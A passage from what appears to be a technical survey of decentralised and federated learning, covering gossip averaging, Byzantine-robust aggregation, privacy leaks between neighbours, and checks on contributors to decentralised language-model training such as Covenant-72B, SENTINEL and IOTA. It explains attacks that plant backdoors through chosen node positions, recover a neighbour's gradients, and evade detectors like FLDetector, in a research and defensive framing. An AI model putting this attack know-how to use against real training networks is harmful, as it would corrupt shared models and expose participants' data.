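| Torus | 100 | 4 | 58 | 232 |
| Hypercube | 128 | 7 | 16 | 112 |
| Complete | 100 | 99 | 1 | 99 |

A ring needs the least traffic per round but by far the most in total to reach agreement. The spectral gap of a large ring with n participants is roughly 13/n², so ten times as many participants need about a hundred times as many rounds.

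Changing partners between rounds avoids this problem. *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning* (2021) lists a changing pattern, with two neighbours per round, whose gap does not shrink as the network grows. For example, suppose 128 participants are numbered in binary and each averages with one partner per round. In the first round, partners' numbers differ only in the first digit, in the second round only in the second digit, and so on. After seven rounds, everyone holds the exact average.

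### Combining gossip with training

Decentralised SGD takes one gossip step for each gradient step:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}\,x_j^t-\eta\,g_i(x_i^t).$$

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* that training without a central server can be faster than training with one. Each machine exchanges models only with its neighbours, so no machine handles traffic from all n, and each can compute its gradient while the models are in transit. On slow networks, the method was up to ten times as fast as well-optimised centralised training. Reaching a given training loss took about 80 epochs on one machine and about five on 16 machines arranged in a ring, with each also linked to the machine furthest away.

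Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*, worked out how the network affects convergence. With p = 1 − λ² and strongly convex losses, the loss after T steps exceeds its minimum by at most the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu nT}+\frac{L\,(G_*^2+p\sigma^2)}{\mu^2p^2T^2}+\frac{LD^2}{p}\,e^{-\mu pT/L},$$

ignoring logarithms. As before, σ² is the gradient noise, $G_*$ the heterogeneity at the joint optimum, D the initial distance from it, and L and μ the largest and smallest curvature.

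The first term doesn't contain p, so the network hardly matters when gradients are noisy. In tests with 25 participants and strong noise, a ring, a torus and a complete network needed about the same number of steps. The network matters when noise is low and participants' data differ, because client drift then combines with slow mixing. The value of p is 0.24 for a ring of 10 participants and 0.0026 for a ring of 100, so the larger ring needs about 90 times as many steps to shrink the heterogeneity part of the second term to the same level. Koloskova and colleagues proved that plain decentralised SGD with fixed weights cannot avoid this dependence on $G_*/p$ unless the network is complete.

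The spectral gap, however, is a pessimistic guide. *Beyond spectral gap (extended)* (2023) found that it did not predict which networks trained well once the learning rate was tuned, in deep learning or on convex problems. The gap describes the disagreement that fades most slowly, such as that between opposite sides of a ring, but participants benefit much sooner from averaging with others nearby.

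Mixing is rarely the bottleneck in small groups. A ring of six participants needs about 11 rounds to cut disagreement a hundredfold. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) trained classifiers of tissue images on such a ring, but did not test what happens when a participant or a link fails.

### What an attacker gains

In a network, an attacker can tell one neighbour that a parameter should be 5 and another that it should be −5. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) describes an attack called dissensus that exploits this. The attacker works out which way an honest participant's neighbours are pulling its model and pushes the model the opposite way. In a later attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, the attacker finds the two parts of the network with the weakest connection between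 them and pushes their models apart.

Attackers can also invent participants. He et al. consider two groups, A and B. Within each group, every participant is linked to every other. One honest link joins the groups, and an attacker also has one link to each. Every participant in A holds the value 0.

- B may also hold 0, while the attacker pretends to be the gateway to another group that holds 1. The honest average is then 0.
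- B may hold 1, while the attacker pretends to lead to a group that holds 0. The honest average is then 0.5.

In both cases, the participants in A see a link to a group holding 0 and a link to a group holding 1, so whatever they conclude is off by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. A single attacker with two links can cause this error, however large the groups are.

The attackers' effect therefore depends on their share of the weight in each honest participant's average, much more than on their share of all participants. Even many attackers may have little effect if they have few links.

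Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measured how much the attackers' positions in the network affect an attack's success. They score a set of attackers by adding up, over all rounds, the weight with which the attackers' values reach honest participants, and search for the set with the highest score. In one network of 50 participants with a dense core and a sparse periphery, five randomly placed attackers planted a backdoor that worked on honest participants' models 17.0% of the time. The backdoor worked 60.6% of the time when the attackers were in the best positions the search found.

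They also tested BALANCE, a 2024 defence in which participants reject neighbours' models that are too far from their own. The original evaluation had kept the attackers in fixed positions. With 4 of 20 participants malicious, moving the attackers raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring. A robustness figure for such a network therefore means little unless the evaluators also searched for the most damaging attacker positions.

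### What the network must look like

The honest participants must remain connected when the attackers are removed. Otherwise the attackers control every path between two honest groups and can block or falsify any message between them, so no method can train on all the honest data. On a ring, any two attackers who are not next to each other break this condition.

Being connected is not enough, as the two groups with a single honest link show. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, derived a stricter condition. Let b be the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest participant has, with equal weights on all links. Let $\mu_2$ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest network. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that has each honest participant's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for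 every honest link. A guarantee that relies only on these two numbers is possible only if

$$2b<\mu_2.$$

If the condition fails, for every method there is a network with the same $b$ and $\mu_2$ on which the method does not bring honest participants closer to their average. Giving everyone more honest neighbours does not help unless it also raises $\mu_2$.

| Network of honest participants | $\mu_2$ | Malicious neighbours the condition allows |
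|---|---|---|
| 20, all linked | 20 | 9 |
| Very large random network, 20 honest neighbours each | About 11 | 5 |
| Hypercube of any size | 2 | 0 |
| Ring of 10 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Two groups of 10 with one link between them | 0.17 | 0 |

For a complete network, $\mu_2$ is the number of honest participants, so fewer than a third of all participants may be malicious. Lamport and colleagues found the same limit for generals who exchange unsigned messages. With an honest server the limit rises to one half, because malicious participants can no longer send contradictory messages to different participants.

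An analysis that uses other properties of a ring or a hypercube might still give a guarantee for that network, because the condition does not prove that every method fails there.

### Robust gossip

Suppose a participant holds 1.0, four honest neighbours send 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker sends 100. The five honest values average 0.98, but plain gossip with equal weights gives 17.5.

In trimmed local averaging, every participant applies the trimmed mean. If the participant drops the highest and the lowest value it received and averages the rest with its own, it gets 1.05. He and colleagues note that this method needs an honest majority around every honest participant and a densely linked network. It can also block honest information. In their tests, one group held the digits 0 to 4, another held 5 to 9, and a single link joined them. The trimmed mean and the geometric median reached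 only 50% accuracy, even with no attackers. The participant at the end of the link received one unusual model from the other group and many similar ones from its own, so it discarded the unusual one.

ClippedGossip limits how far each neighbour can pull:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\sum_j W_{ij}\,\mathrm{clip}(x_j-x_i,\tau_i),$$

where clip shortens any difference longer than $\tau_i$ to that length. With a limit of 0.3, the participant in the example moves to 1.03. A model from a distant group still has some influence, and in the test with divided digits, ClippedGossip did about as well as plain gossip.

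He and colleagues proved that training with ClippedGossip and participant momentum reaches a squared gradient of the order of

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}G^2}{\gamma^2},$$

where γ is the spectral gap of the honest network and $\delta_{\max}$ the largest share of weight that attackers have around any honest participant. The guarantee requires $\delta_{\max}$ to be small compared with γ². A server would correspond to γ = 1, so a gap of 0.1 can multiply the remaining error by 100. A few random links can help a great deal. One extra link between the two groups of digits raised the gap from 0.015 to 0.029.

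*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) points out that the proof relies on a limit $\tau_i$ that participants cannot calculate in practice, because it depends on the distances to honest neighbours and they don't know which neighbours are honest. The practical rule from He and colleagues instead sets the limit from the distances to the closest neighbours. It did well in their tests, but the proof does not cover it.

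Gaucher and colleagues' method, CS+, sets the limit $\tau_i$ without this knowledge. It needs only an upper bound on b, and uses the 2b-th largest distance to a neighbour. In the example, b = 1 and the two largest distances are 99 and 0.3, so the limit is again 0.3. CS+ has a guarantee whenever 4b is below $\mu_2$, which allows two malicious neighbours in the random network above.

The same analysis covers several methods. The last column gives the share of attackers for which each has a guarantee in a complete network.

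| Method | Condition | Complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any method | $2b<\mu_2$ | Under 1/3 |
| CS+ | $4b<\mu_2$ | Under 1/5 |
| Dropping the b most distant neighbours | $8b<\mu_2$ | Under 1/9 |
| ClippedGossip, if honest neighbours are known | $8b<\mu_2$ | Under 1/9 |
| IOS, an outlier filter from 2023 | $8b\sqrt{h}\le\mu_2$, with h honest participants | About 1% for h = 100 |

Gaucher and colleagues tested these methods on handwritten digits. The Spectral Heterogeneity attack did more damage than the dissensus and A Little Is Enough attacks to every method except CS+, which was highly resilient.

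Every round of robust gossip reduces disagreement among honest participants but lets attackers shift their average a little, and these shifts add up. In a poorly connected network, honest participants can end up in complete agreement yet further from their original average than when they started. For training, the guarantee still improves if participants gossip several times between gradient steps, although this increases traffic.

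These methods aim only to bring participants closer to the average. A stricter goal is to agree on a point that always lies among the honest participants' starting models. Gaucher and colleagues cite a proof that repeated exchanges cannot achieve this with fewer than (d + 2)f + 1 participants. With one attacker and a million parameters, at least 1,000,003 participants would be needed.

### Preventing contradictory messages

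Participants can also use a broadcast protocol to check that a sender gave everyone the same update. They forward what they received from the sender and compare copies. If every message carries a digital signature, two different signed updates from one sender for the same round prove that the sender cheated. Once all honest participants hold identical copies of all updates, each can apply the same robust rule that a server would use. The fraction of attackers they can tolerate then rises to the rule's own limit, which is at most one half.

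Signatures also defeat an attacker who invents a group, if everyone has a list of genuine members and their keys. He et al. consider such a list unrealistic for general networks. They also note that communication grows with the square of the number of participants. With 100 participants, comparing copies of one update takes about 10,000 messages, and comparing everyone's takes about a million per round. Forwarding short fingerprints instead of whole updates keeps these messages small, but everyone still needs a copy of every update, which removes the main saving of a sparse network.

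Signed broadcast is practical for four hospitals or three laboratories. They know each other's identities and can all be linked directly, so it suits them better than robust gossip, which is more useful when there are many participants and each can reach only some of the others.

### What neighbours can see

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, found that removing the server weakens privacy, although supporters of decentralised learning often argue that it improves it. Without a server, each participant sends its own model to all its neighbours, who would otherwise see only the combined model.

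In a sparse network, the model a participant shares with its neighbors mostly reflects its own data and that of a few participants nearby, especially before the participants reach agreement. Pasquini and colleagues found that this makes membership inference easier than in federated learning. Adding links reduces this leak but gives an attacker more messages to combine.

Suppose a victim has two neighbours, the attacker and an honest participant who is also linked to the attacker. In one round the victim sends 4, the honest neighbour 10 and the attacker 7. The victim averages these three numbers to get 7, takes a gradient step with η = 0.1 and sends 6.8. The attacker knows the three numbers that were averaged, so it can compute the victim's gradient, (7 − 6.8)/0.1 = 2. This works whenever the attacker is linked to all of the victim's neighbours. Gradient inversion applied to gradients obtained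 this way recovered images from batches of 16 as well as a curious server could have.

An attacker in this position can also control the victim's average, using the formula for setting a plain average to any value. In one round, the attacker replaces the victim's model with one designed to leak data, and in the next it collects the result.

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no network without a central server protects participants from each other as well as federated learning does. Without further protection, however, a curious federated server sees every update. If the server is removed, many participants each see some of the updates, and any of them may see them all if they can choose enough neighbours. Participants who link only to people they trust avoid much of this risk.

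The usual defences are also weaker without a central server. Secure aggregation can hide each neighbour's model within a sum, but two colluding participants whose neighbours differ only by the victim can subtract their sums to recover the victim's model. Clipping makes takeovers harder, but it also keeps each model closer to its owner's data, so the model reveals more about that data.

### Noise suited to a network

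Without a trusted server, participants have to add their own noise for differential privacy, which reduces accuracy more than noise added by a server would. However, nobody in the network sees all the messages. Data from a distant participant reach an observer only after being averaged with other participants' noisy values, so the privacy loss may shrink with distance. Pasquini and colleagues cite early work on this, including *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* by Cyffers and Bellet (2020), but call the results so far limited.

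Distance alone is not enough to protect a participant's value. Suppose A, B and C are consecutive participants on a ring, with noisy values of 12, 6 and 3, and A and C are not linked. B first sends C its 6. B then averages its value with those of A and C, and sends C the result, 7. C multiplies 7 by 3, subtracts 6 and 3, and gets A's noisy value, 12. If B had two more neighbours whose messages C did not receive, C could recover only the sum of their noisy values and A's. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation √3 times as large as the noise in A's value alone. Protection therefore depends on how many other participants' values an observer cannot separate, and immediate neighbours always see a participant's noisy value directly.

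Two neighbours can also add noise that cancels, like the secret-seed noise used with a server. In a network, this noise takes time to disappear because the neighbours' values must first mix. On the ring of four, noise of 30 and −30 on two neighbours leaves errors of at most 10 after one round and 3.3 after two.

A malicious neighbour can subtract the noise it shares with a participant, so the cancelling noise doesn't protect a participant whose neighbours are all colluding attackers. Participants therefore also need to add some independent noise, as they do when training with a server.

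## Training language models on strangers' computers

When participants contribute hardware and the organiser hands out public text, privacy and differences between participants' data matter much less. The main problems are slow connections, sabotage and people who claim payment for work they haven't done. Public data helps with the last two, because the organiser can test an update on the text it should have been computed from, or repeat the computation.

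### How Covenant-72B kept traffic low

Covenant AI trained its 72-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own token. The training method builds on DiLoCo, a form of federated averaging for language models. Each participant takes many local steps with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. A second, outer optimiser then applies the participants' average change to the shared model.

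SparseLoCo adds heavy compression. After 30 local steps have changed the model by $\Delta_i$, participant i sends $m_i$ and stores the remainder $e_i$ (error feedback):

$$m_i=C(0.95\,e_i+\Delta_i),\qquad e_i\leftarrow 0.95\,e_i+\Delta_i-m_i.$$

Every participant downloads the selected messages and adds α times their average to the model. Lidin and colleagues used α = 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 when progress slowed near the end.

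The compression C divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and keeps the 64 largest changes in each. A position within the block takes 12 bits and a value takes 2, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. At 32 bits per number, the uncompressed block would need 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

With 20 participants, each round consisted of 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication, so the processors were busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, spent 8.3 minutes communicating for every 38 minutes of computation.

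Lidin and colleagues give connection speeds of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, which don't fit these times. One update is still about 2 gigabytes after 146-fold compression. If the speeds are in megabits per second, uploading it would take over two minutes and downloading 19 others would take about ten. The times make more sense if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which is worth checking before choosing minimum connection speeds for a similar run.

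### Scoring updates by their results

A validator running a program called Gauntlet decided which updates to use:

1. It ran quick checks on every participant, for example that it was online and working from the current model.
2. For some participants, it measured how much their update lowered the loss on a small sample of text. It kept a long-term ranking because a single measurement is noisy.
3. It compared the improvement on the text assigned to the participant with the improvement on other text.
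4. It selected up to 20 of the highest-scoring updates, whose lengths were then scaled relative to the median length.

The comparison in step 3 is meant to catch copying. An update usually improves the model most on the text it was trained on, so an update copied from another participant should have no advantage on the copier's assigned text. Participants whose updates improved the model more on other text than on their assigned text received a negative score.

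On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9. At least 70 took part over the whole run. The rejected updates may have been late, faulty or dishonest, but the averages do not show which. The run shows that training can succeed with open participation, but it does not measure resistance to a determined attacker.

Gauntlet's score can miss a backdoor because it measures the loss only on ordinary text. Scaling limits each contributor's share of the average to roughly a seventeenth, but a contributor who ranks highly can contribute every round. Participants also have to trust the validator, which chooses whose work counts.

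### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models trained in data centres, K2 (65 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and with INTELLECT-1. These are the accuracies without any worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
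| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% | 71.8% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 43.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% |
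| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% | 63.3% |

Covenant-72B roughly matches the two data-centre models. Its training used about 57% as much computation as LLaMA-2-70B's, estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the models were also trained on different text. Covenant-72B's last 14.2 billion tokens included instructions, code and mathematics, which improved its results on the more complex tests.

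However, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than all four. Covenant-72B's chat version solved 26.3% of the competition problems in the MATH test, compared with K2's 19.1%, but leading models were solving nearly all of them by 2025.

BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, made before the Covenant-72B report, that decentralised runs were about 1,000 times smaller than those of the leading laboratories. Decentralised runs were growing 20-fold a year and the laboratories' runs fivefold. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five years, but Epoch AI said this would take enormous resources.

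### Why splitting a model by layers defeats robust averaging

Each participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model, so the organisers expected each to have at least eight B200 processors. Pipeline parallelism lets people with smaller machines take part by dividing the model's layers into consecutive stages and giving each participant one stage. A participant receives activations (the intermediate results for a piece of text) from the previous stage, applies its own layers and passes the result on. Gradients then travel back through the stages. Several participants hold copies of each stage and work on different text.

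A robust rule compares updates that all estimate roughly the same gradient. Activations differ from text to text, and the next stage receives only one set for each text, so there are no comparable values to take a median of. If the activations are false, every honest participant at a later stage computes with them and produces a bad gradient. Suppose a quarter of the participants at each of ten stages are malicious and each text takes a random route. Only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of the texts would avoid all the attackers. A robust rule that later combined the gradients from copies of the same stage would then receive bad gradients even from the honest majority.

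Crashes are easier to handle than false activations because a missing answer is obvious, while a false activation arrives on time and in the right format. In *Go With The Flow*, Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025) handle crashes by routing work around participants who disappear.

### Watching for unusual activations

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of the activations h that the $n_s$ participants at stage s send:

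$$M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}h_i^t,$$

with β = 0.9, and a similar average for the gradients that come back. It measures how far each new vector is from the average in four ways, including the average absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. A participant is suspect if any of these distances is far outside the recent normal range. The verifier sets that range from the quartiles of past distances and adjusts it to keep false alarms below a target such as 1%.

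An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban. Smaller deviations lead to a ban after five violations, but one violation is forgiven after 100 clean steps. When a verifier flags a participant, it warns the verifiers further along so they do not blame honest participants for passing on bad data.

In most tests, participants trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Precision is the share of banned participants who were malicious, recall is the share of malicious participants who were banned, and F1 combines the two.

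| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| 10% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.98 | 3.82 |
| Mixed attacks | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Mixed activation attacks, 4 billion parameters, 176 participants | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.71 | 3.67 |

Without verification, the zeros raised the final loss to 11.76. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that F1 was consistently above 90%, but it fell short of that for the largest model and the mixed attacks. They argue that attacks too weak to detect do little harm, and prove that the remaining error is proportional to the detection threshold. Still, flipping gradient signs raised the loss by about 0.16, more than the roughly 0.1 difference in loss between the 0.6-billion-parameter model and one twice its size.

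Defences can also ban honest participants by mistake. When attackers sent old activations during training of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, detection precision fell to 37.5%, so five in eight banned participants were honest.

SENTINEL detected attackers who knew the method and tried to shift the average gradually. It also worked when up to 60% of the malicious participants colluded, but false alarms rose sharply above that share.

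The method assumes that all verifiers are honest, that honest participants run the first and last stages, and that nobody attacks during a warm-up of about 1,000 steps. Fewer than half of the participants at each stage may be malicious, which is a demanding condition when stages are small. The main tests used 16 stages of eight participants and placed exactly two attackers at each. If the organiser instead assigned participants to the 14 middle stages at random, and a quarter of them were malicious, at least one stage would lack an honest majority about four times in five. With 100 participants per stage, Dolatabadi and colleagues' formula guarantees honest majorities at all 16 stages with 99% probability, as long as no more than about 31% of participants are malicious.

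### Agora: open participation with a trusted core

The company Pluralis, whose researchers developed SENTINEL, also ran a public test of pipeline training. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The run lasted 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, with at most about 60 taking part at once.

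The activations for one 4,096-token text would normally take up 671 megabits, which takes 3.4 seconds to send at the minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second. The median computation on a contributor's machine took less than 0.3 seconds. Agora therefore requires everything the layers add to a token's vector of 5,120 numbers to lie in a shared subspace of about 51 dimensions. Participants send only the coordinates in that subspace, and the next stage reconstructs the whole vector from them. Every 20 steps, copies of the same stage average 5% of their parameters in the background, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps.

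The run processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of available computing capacity, 63% of the figure for a comparable model in a data centre. Its training loss stayed slightly above that of a centralised run with the same compression, though the centralised run covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and then recovered.

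Pluralis kept control of the most sensitive parts. It ran the first and last stages, which provided about 30% of the computing capacity, and four machines in each middle stage. Only its machines calculated the averages. An admission service checked that newcomers ran unmodified software and issued temporary credentials. Pluralis had machines at every stage and could have assembled the complete model, although Avraham and colleagues stress that no participant holds all of it.

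The software check matters because the averages weight each participant by the number of examples it has processed, and an altered program could inflate that count. The check is hard to enforce on a machine that someone else owns. The failure tests for averaging shut machines down partway through a round, so they show that the system tolerates dropouts but provide little evidence about sabotage.

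### Checking the work by repeating it

Recomputation tests directly whether a participant did the assigned work. *INCENTIVISED ORCHESTRATED TRAINING ARCHITECTURE (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes validators who choose a participant, rerun part of its training and compare the activations. Participants earn rewards in proportion to the number of backward passes that the validators confirm. Participants don't know when they are being checked, so they cannot behave well only during checks. If validators check a random tenth of participants in each period, someone who always cheats has a 90% chance of being selected within 22 periods.

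Two honest machines may produce slightly different numbers, so the comparison needs some tolerance. IOTA uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. On its own, this measure would not detect activations multiplied by ten, because their direction is unchanged. Participants also have to run exactly the prescribed program, so they cannot try a better method.

Dolatabadi and colleagues object that occasional checks can come too late, because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. Repeating every computation would avoid the delay but use half of the computing power.

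Verde, a system from 2025, uses refereed delegation, in which several parties do the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverge and reruns only that step. Repeated halving finds the step among a million in about 20 comparisons. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would make rerunning unnecessary, but it would have to cover far more than RoFL's proofs of length, which are already slow.

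| Check | Extra computation | Whom participants must trust | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring results (Gauntlet) | Small test batches for some updates | The validator | Backdoors that do not raise the loss on ordinary text |
| Statistical monitoring (SENTINEL) | Little; ordinary processors are enough | Verifiers, the first and last stages, and everyone during warm-up | Small or gradual changes, and some gradient attacks |
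| Recomputation (IOTA) | As much as the share of work checked | The validators and the coordinator | Cheating between checks, and changes within the tolerance |

Recomputation can also expose a participant who trained on false data, because the validator knows which text the participant should have used. None of these checks would detect harmful documents that were already in the public text.

### What has become of the projects

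Covenant AI has left Bittensor. The company's founder, Samuel Dare, accused one person of never having given up control of the network and of selling tokens to pressure Covenant AI, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Dare said the company would continue its decentralised training work elsewhere. Gauntlet ran on Bittensor, so an assessment of such a system should also consider who controls the network that pays contributors.

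IOTA is still active. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release from October 2026, reported that IOTA planned a development kit and a platform for training models on its network. Chutes, another Bittensor project, announced a training run for a model with 8 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards, at a reported cost of $6,500.

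## Testing a system before relying on it

Proofs hold only under their assumptions, and a real run will violate some of those assumptions. An organiser therefore has to test the chosen aggregation rule, privacy measures and training method together, on data like the participants' own. Each test should change only one thing from an earlier test, so that the organiser can tell what caused a poor result.

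### The order of the tests

| Test | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training on pooled data | Each participant training alone | Benefit of sharing |
| 2. Federated training with a plain average, no attack | Test 1 | Client drift and bugs |
| 3. Each defence, no attack | Test 2 | Cost of the defence |
| 4. Attacks designed against that defence | Test 3, and a run without the attackers | Damage from the attack |
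| 5. Each privacy measure alone, plain average, no attack | Test 2 | Cost of that measure |
| 6. Everything together, under attack | Tests 2 to 5 | How the measures interfere |

Hospitals can run the pooled-training baseline in Test 1 without moving any records, because distributed SGD on all the data is equivalent to pooled training, though it takes many rounds.

Each test needs several runs with different random seeds. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) compared eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, split among the four to six hospitals or regions the records came from. On the breast cancer data, plain averaging without attackers failed in 10 of 20 runs at the learning rate published with the benchmark. An organiser who made only one run with an attacker and one without could easily have blamed the attacker for a failure that had another cause.

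In test 3, the server assumes f attackers although there are none. On skin images from six centres, plain averaging reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) of 49.6%, compared with 49.4% for centred clipping, 44.3% for the median and 23.2% for Krum.

Test 4 needs a second comparison because an attacking hospital does harm both by sending false updates and by withholding honest ones. Malkani separated these effects by repeating each run with the attacker absent. One skin centre held 53.4% of the training images. When it attacked, accuracy under the median fell by 11.3 points, of which 7.5 came from losing its data and only 3.8 from the false updates. When the server weighted the median by the number of images, the false updates alone lowered accuracy by 25.1 points, because a participant with more than half the weight always determines a weighted median.

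This method can make a rule look better than it is. On heart disease records from four hospitals, leaving out the largest hospital lowered accuracy by 19.1 points under the median, and an attack by that hospital did no further damage. But leaving it out lowered accuracy by only 8.2 points under the plain average, so much of the median's loss came from how badly it combined the contributions of the three remaining hospitals. In total, the attack lowered accuracy by 18.8 points under the median and 15.4 under the plain average.

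In test 5, clipping should come before noise, because clipping alone can bias the model. Secure aggregation should return the same sum as ordinary addition, up to rounding, so any other difference is a bug.

Test 6 shows whether the separate losses in accuracy add up. Suppose accuracy is 80% in test 2, and the defence lowers it by 2 points, the attack by 4 and the noise by 3. If the measures did not interfere with each other, the complete system would reach 71%. If it reaches only 65%, the interaction lowers accuracy by another 6 points.

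### Why accuracy can mislead

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, simulated a task resembling fraud detection or clinical risk scoring, using 12,000 synthetic records, about 30% of them positive. Five of the 20 participants reversed and doubled their updates. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measured how well the model flagged positive records.

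| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Positives found, out of about 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 0.841 | 0.722 | 500 |
| Trimmed mean, attack | 0.767 | 0.393 | 180 |
| Trimmed mean and privacy noise, attack | 0.651 | 0.119 | 60 |
| Plain average, attack | 0.677 | 0.030 | 12 |

The last column is an estimate from the other two. For example, an accuracy of 0.677 on 2,400 test records means 775 errors, and with that many errors, an F1 of 0.030 means the model found about 12 positives.

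A model that always predicted "negative" would have an accuracy of about 0.70, higher than that of plain averaging under attack. The version with trimming and noise had the lowest accuracy in the table, but it found nearly five times as many positives as plain averaging under attack.

The study leaves out some of the tests listed above. Nayak gives no F1 score for the trimmed mean without attackers, so the fall from 0.722 to 0.393 could come from the attack or from the trimming, which discarded 12 of the 20 values for each parameter. The privacy formula also wrongly includes a factor of 1/20, as if each participant had only a one-in-twenty chance of joining a round, when everyone joined every round. At these settings, the formula gives an ε of about 9 with that factor and 186 without it. The noise thus greatly damaged the model while providing almost no formal privacy.

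### Faults in published evaluations

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and repeated some of the experiments under harder conditions.

About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is easy to learn even under attack. When 20% of participants were malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 points on CIFAR10, a set of photographs.

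About half the papers gave all participants similar data. Tests that use differing data also vary in difficulty. One common method puts participants into groups with similar data within each group, while another gives every participant different data. At the most uneven setting of each method, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy under attack on images of clothing with the first method and 59% with the second.

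About 40% of the papers used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. Khan and colleagues designed an attack against FLDetector, a defence that predicts each participant's next update from its earlier ones and removes participants whose updates deviate too far from the prediction. Their attackers calculate the same prediction and send it with a small harmful change. With 20% of participants malicious and several local steps per round, FLDetector missed every attacker on three datasets and two-thirds of attackers on CIFAR10.

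A standard attack can be harmless by accident. Malkani found that with one attacker among four or six hospitals, the formula from A Little Is Enough gives a shift of zero, so the attacker sends the average. Any defence would look good in a test with this attack.

Some evaluations give the defence information that a real server would lack, such as the exact number of attackers or a clipping limit tuned against the attack being tested. Malkani instead chose the learning rate, number of rounds and clipping radius using validation data without attacks, and recorded the selection rules, with two dated amendments, before the main runs. Attackers can also change or combine methods. In tests by Yue and colleagues, a clustering defence called FreqFed resisted two attacks separately but failed when half the attackers used one and half used the other. They also suspect that defences can overfit a small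 reference dataset that the server uses in every round, so the final test needs data that no defence has seen.

Average results hide which participants an attack harms most. Only two of the 50 papers (4%) reported results for individual participants. On Malkani's heart data, a version of A Little Is Enough with a fixed shift was the mildest attack on average, but with median aggregation the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points. Overall accuracy is similarly misleading when classes differ in size. When one class had ten times as many training images as each of the others, Khan and colleagues measured an overall accuracy of 48% under attack, but only 27% when every class counted equally.

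Other faults in testing exaggerate the danger of attacks. Many studies of attacks on phones fix the number of attackers in each round, although a real server selects participants at random. If the server selects 10 of 100 participants, about 70 of the 100 must be malicious for at least four attackers to be selected in 99% of rounds. Chen and colleagues also object to reporting results from only the last round, because an attack's success can vary widely between rounds. They report the average and the variation over the last 10% of rounds.

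### What comparisons on equal terms found

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in 2,040 combinations, using two image datasets, two training methods, and data that was either similar or different across clients. The table gives average accuracy under the eight untargeted attacks and the average success rate of the seven targeted attacks, most of which are backdoors. DnC is a filter that removes the updates furthest out along the direction in which updates vary most.

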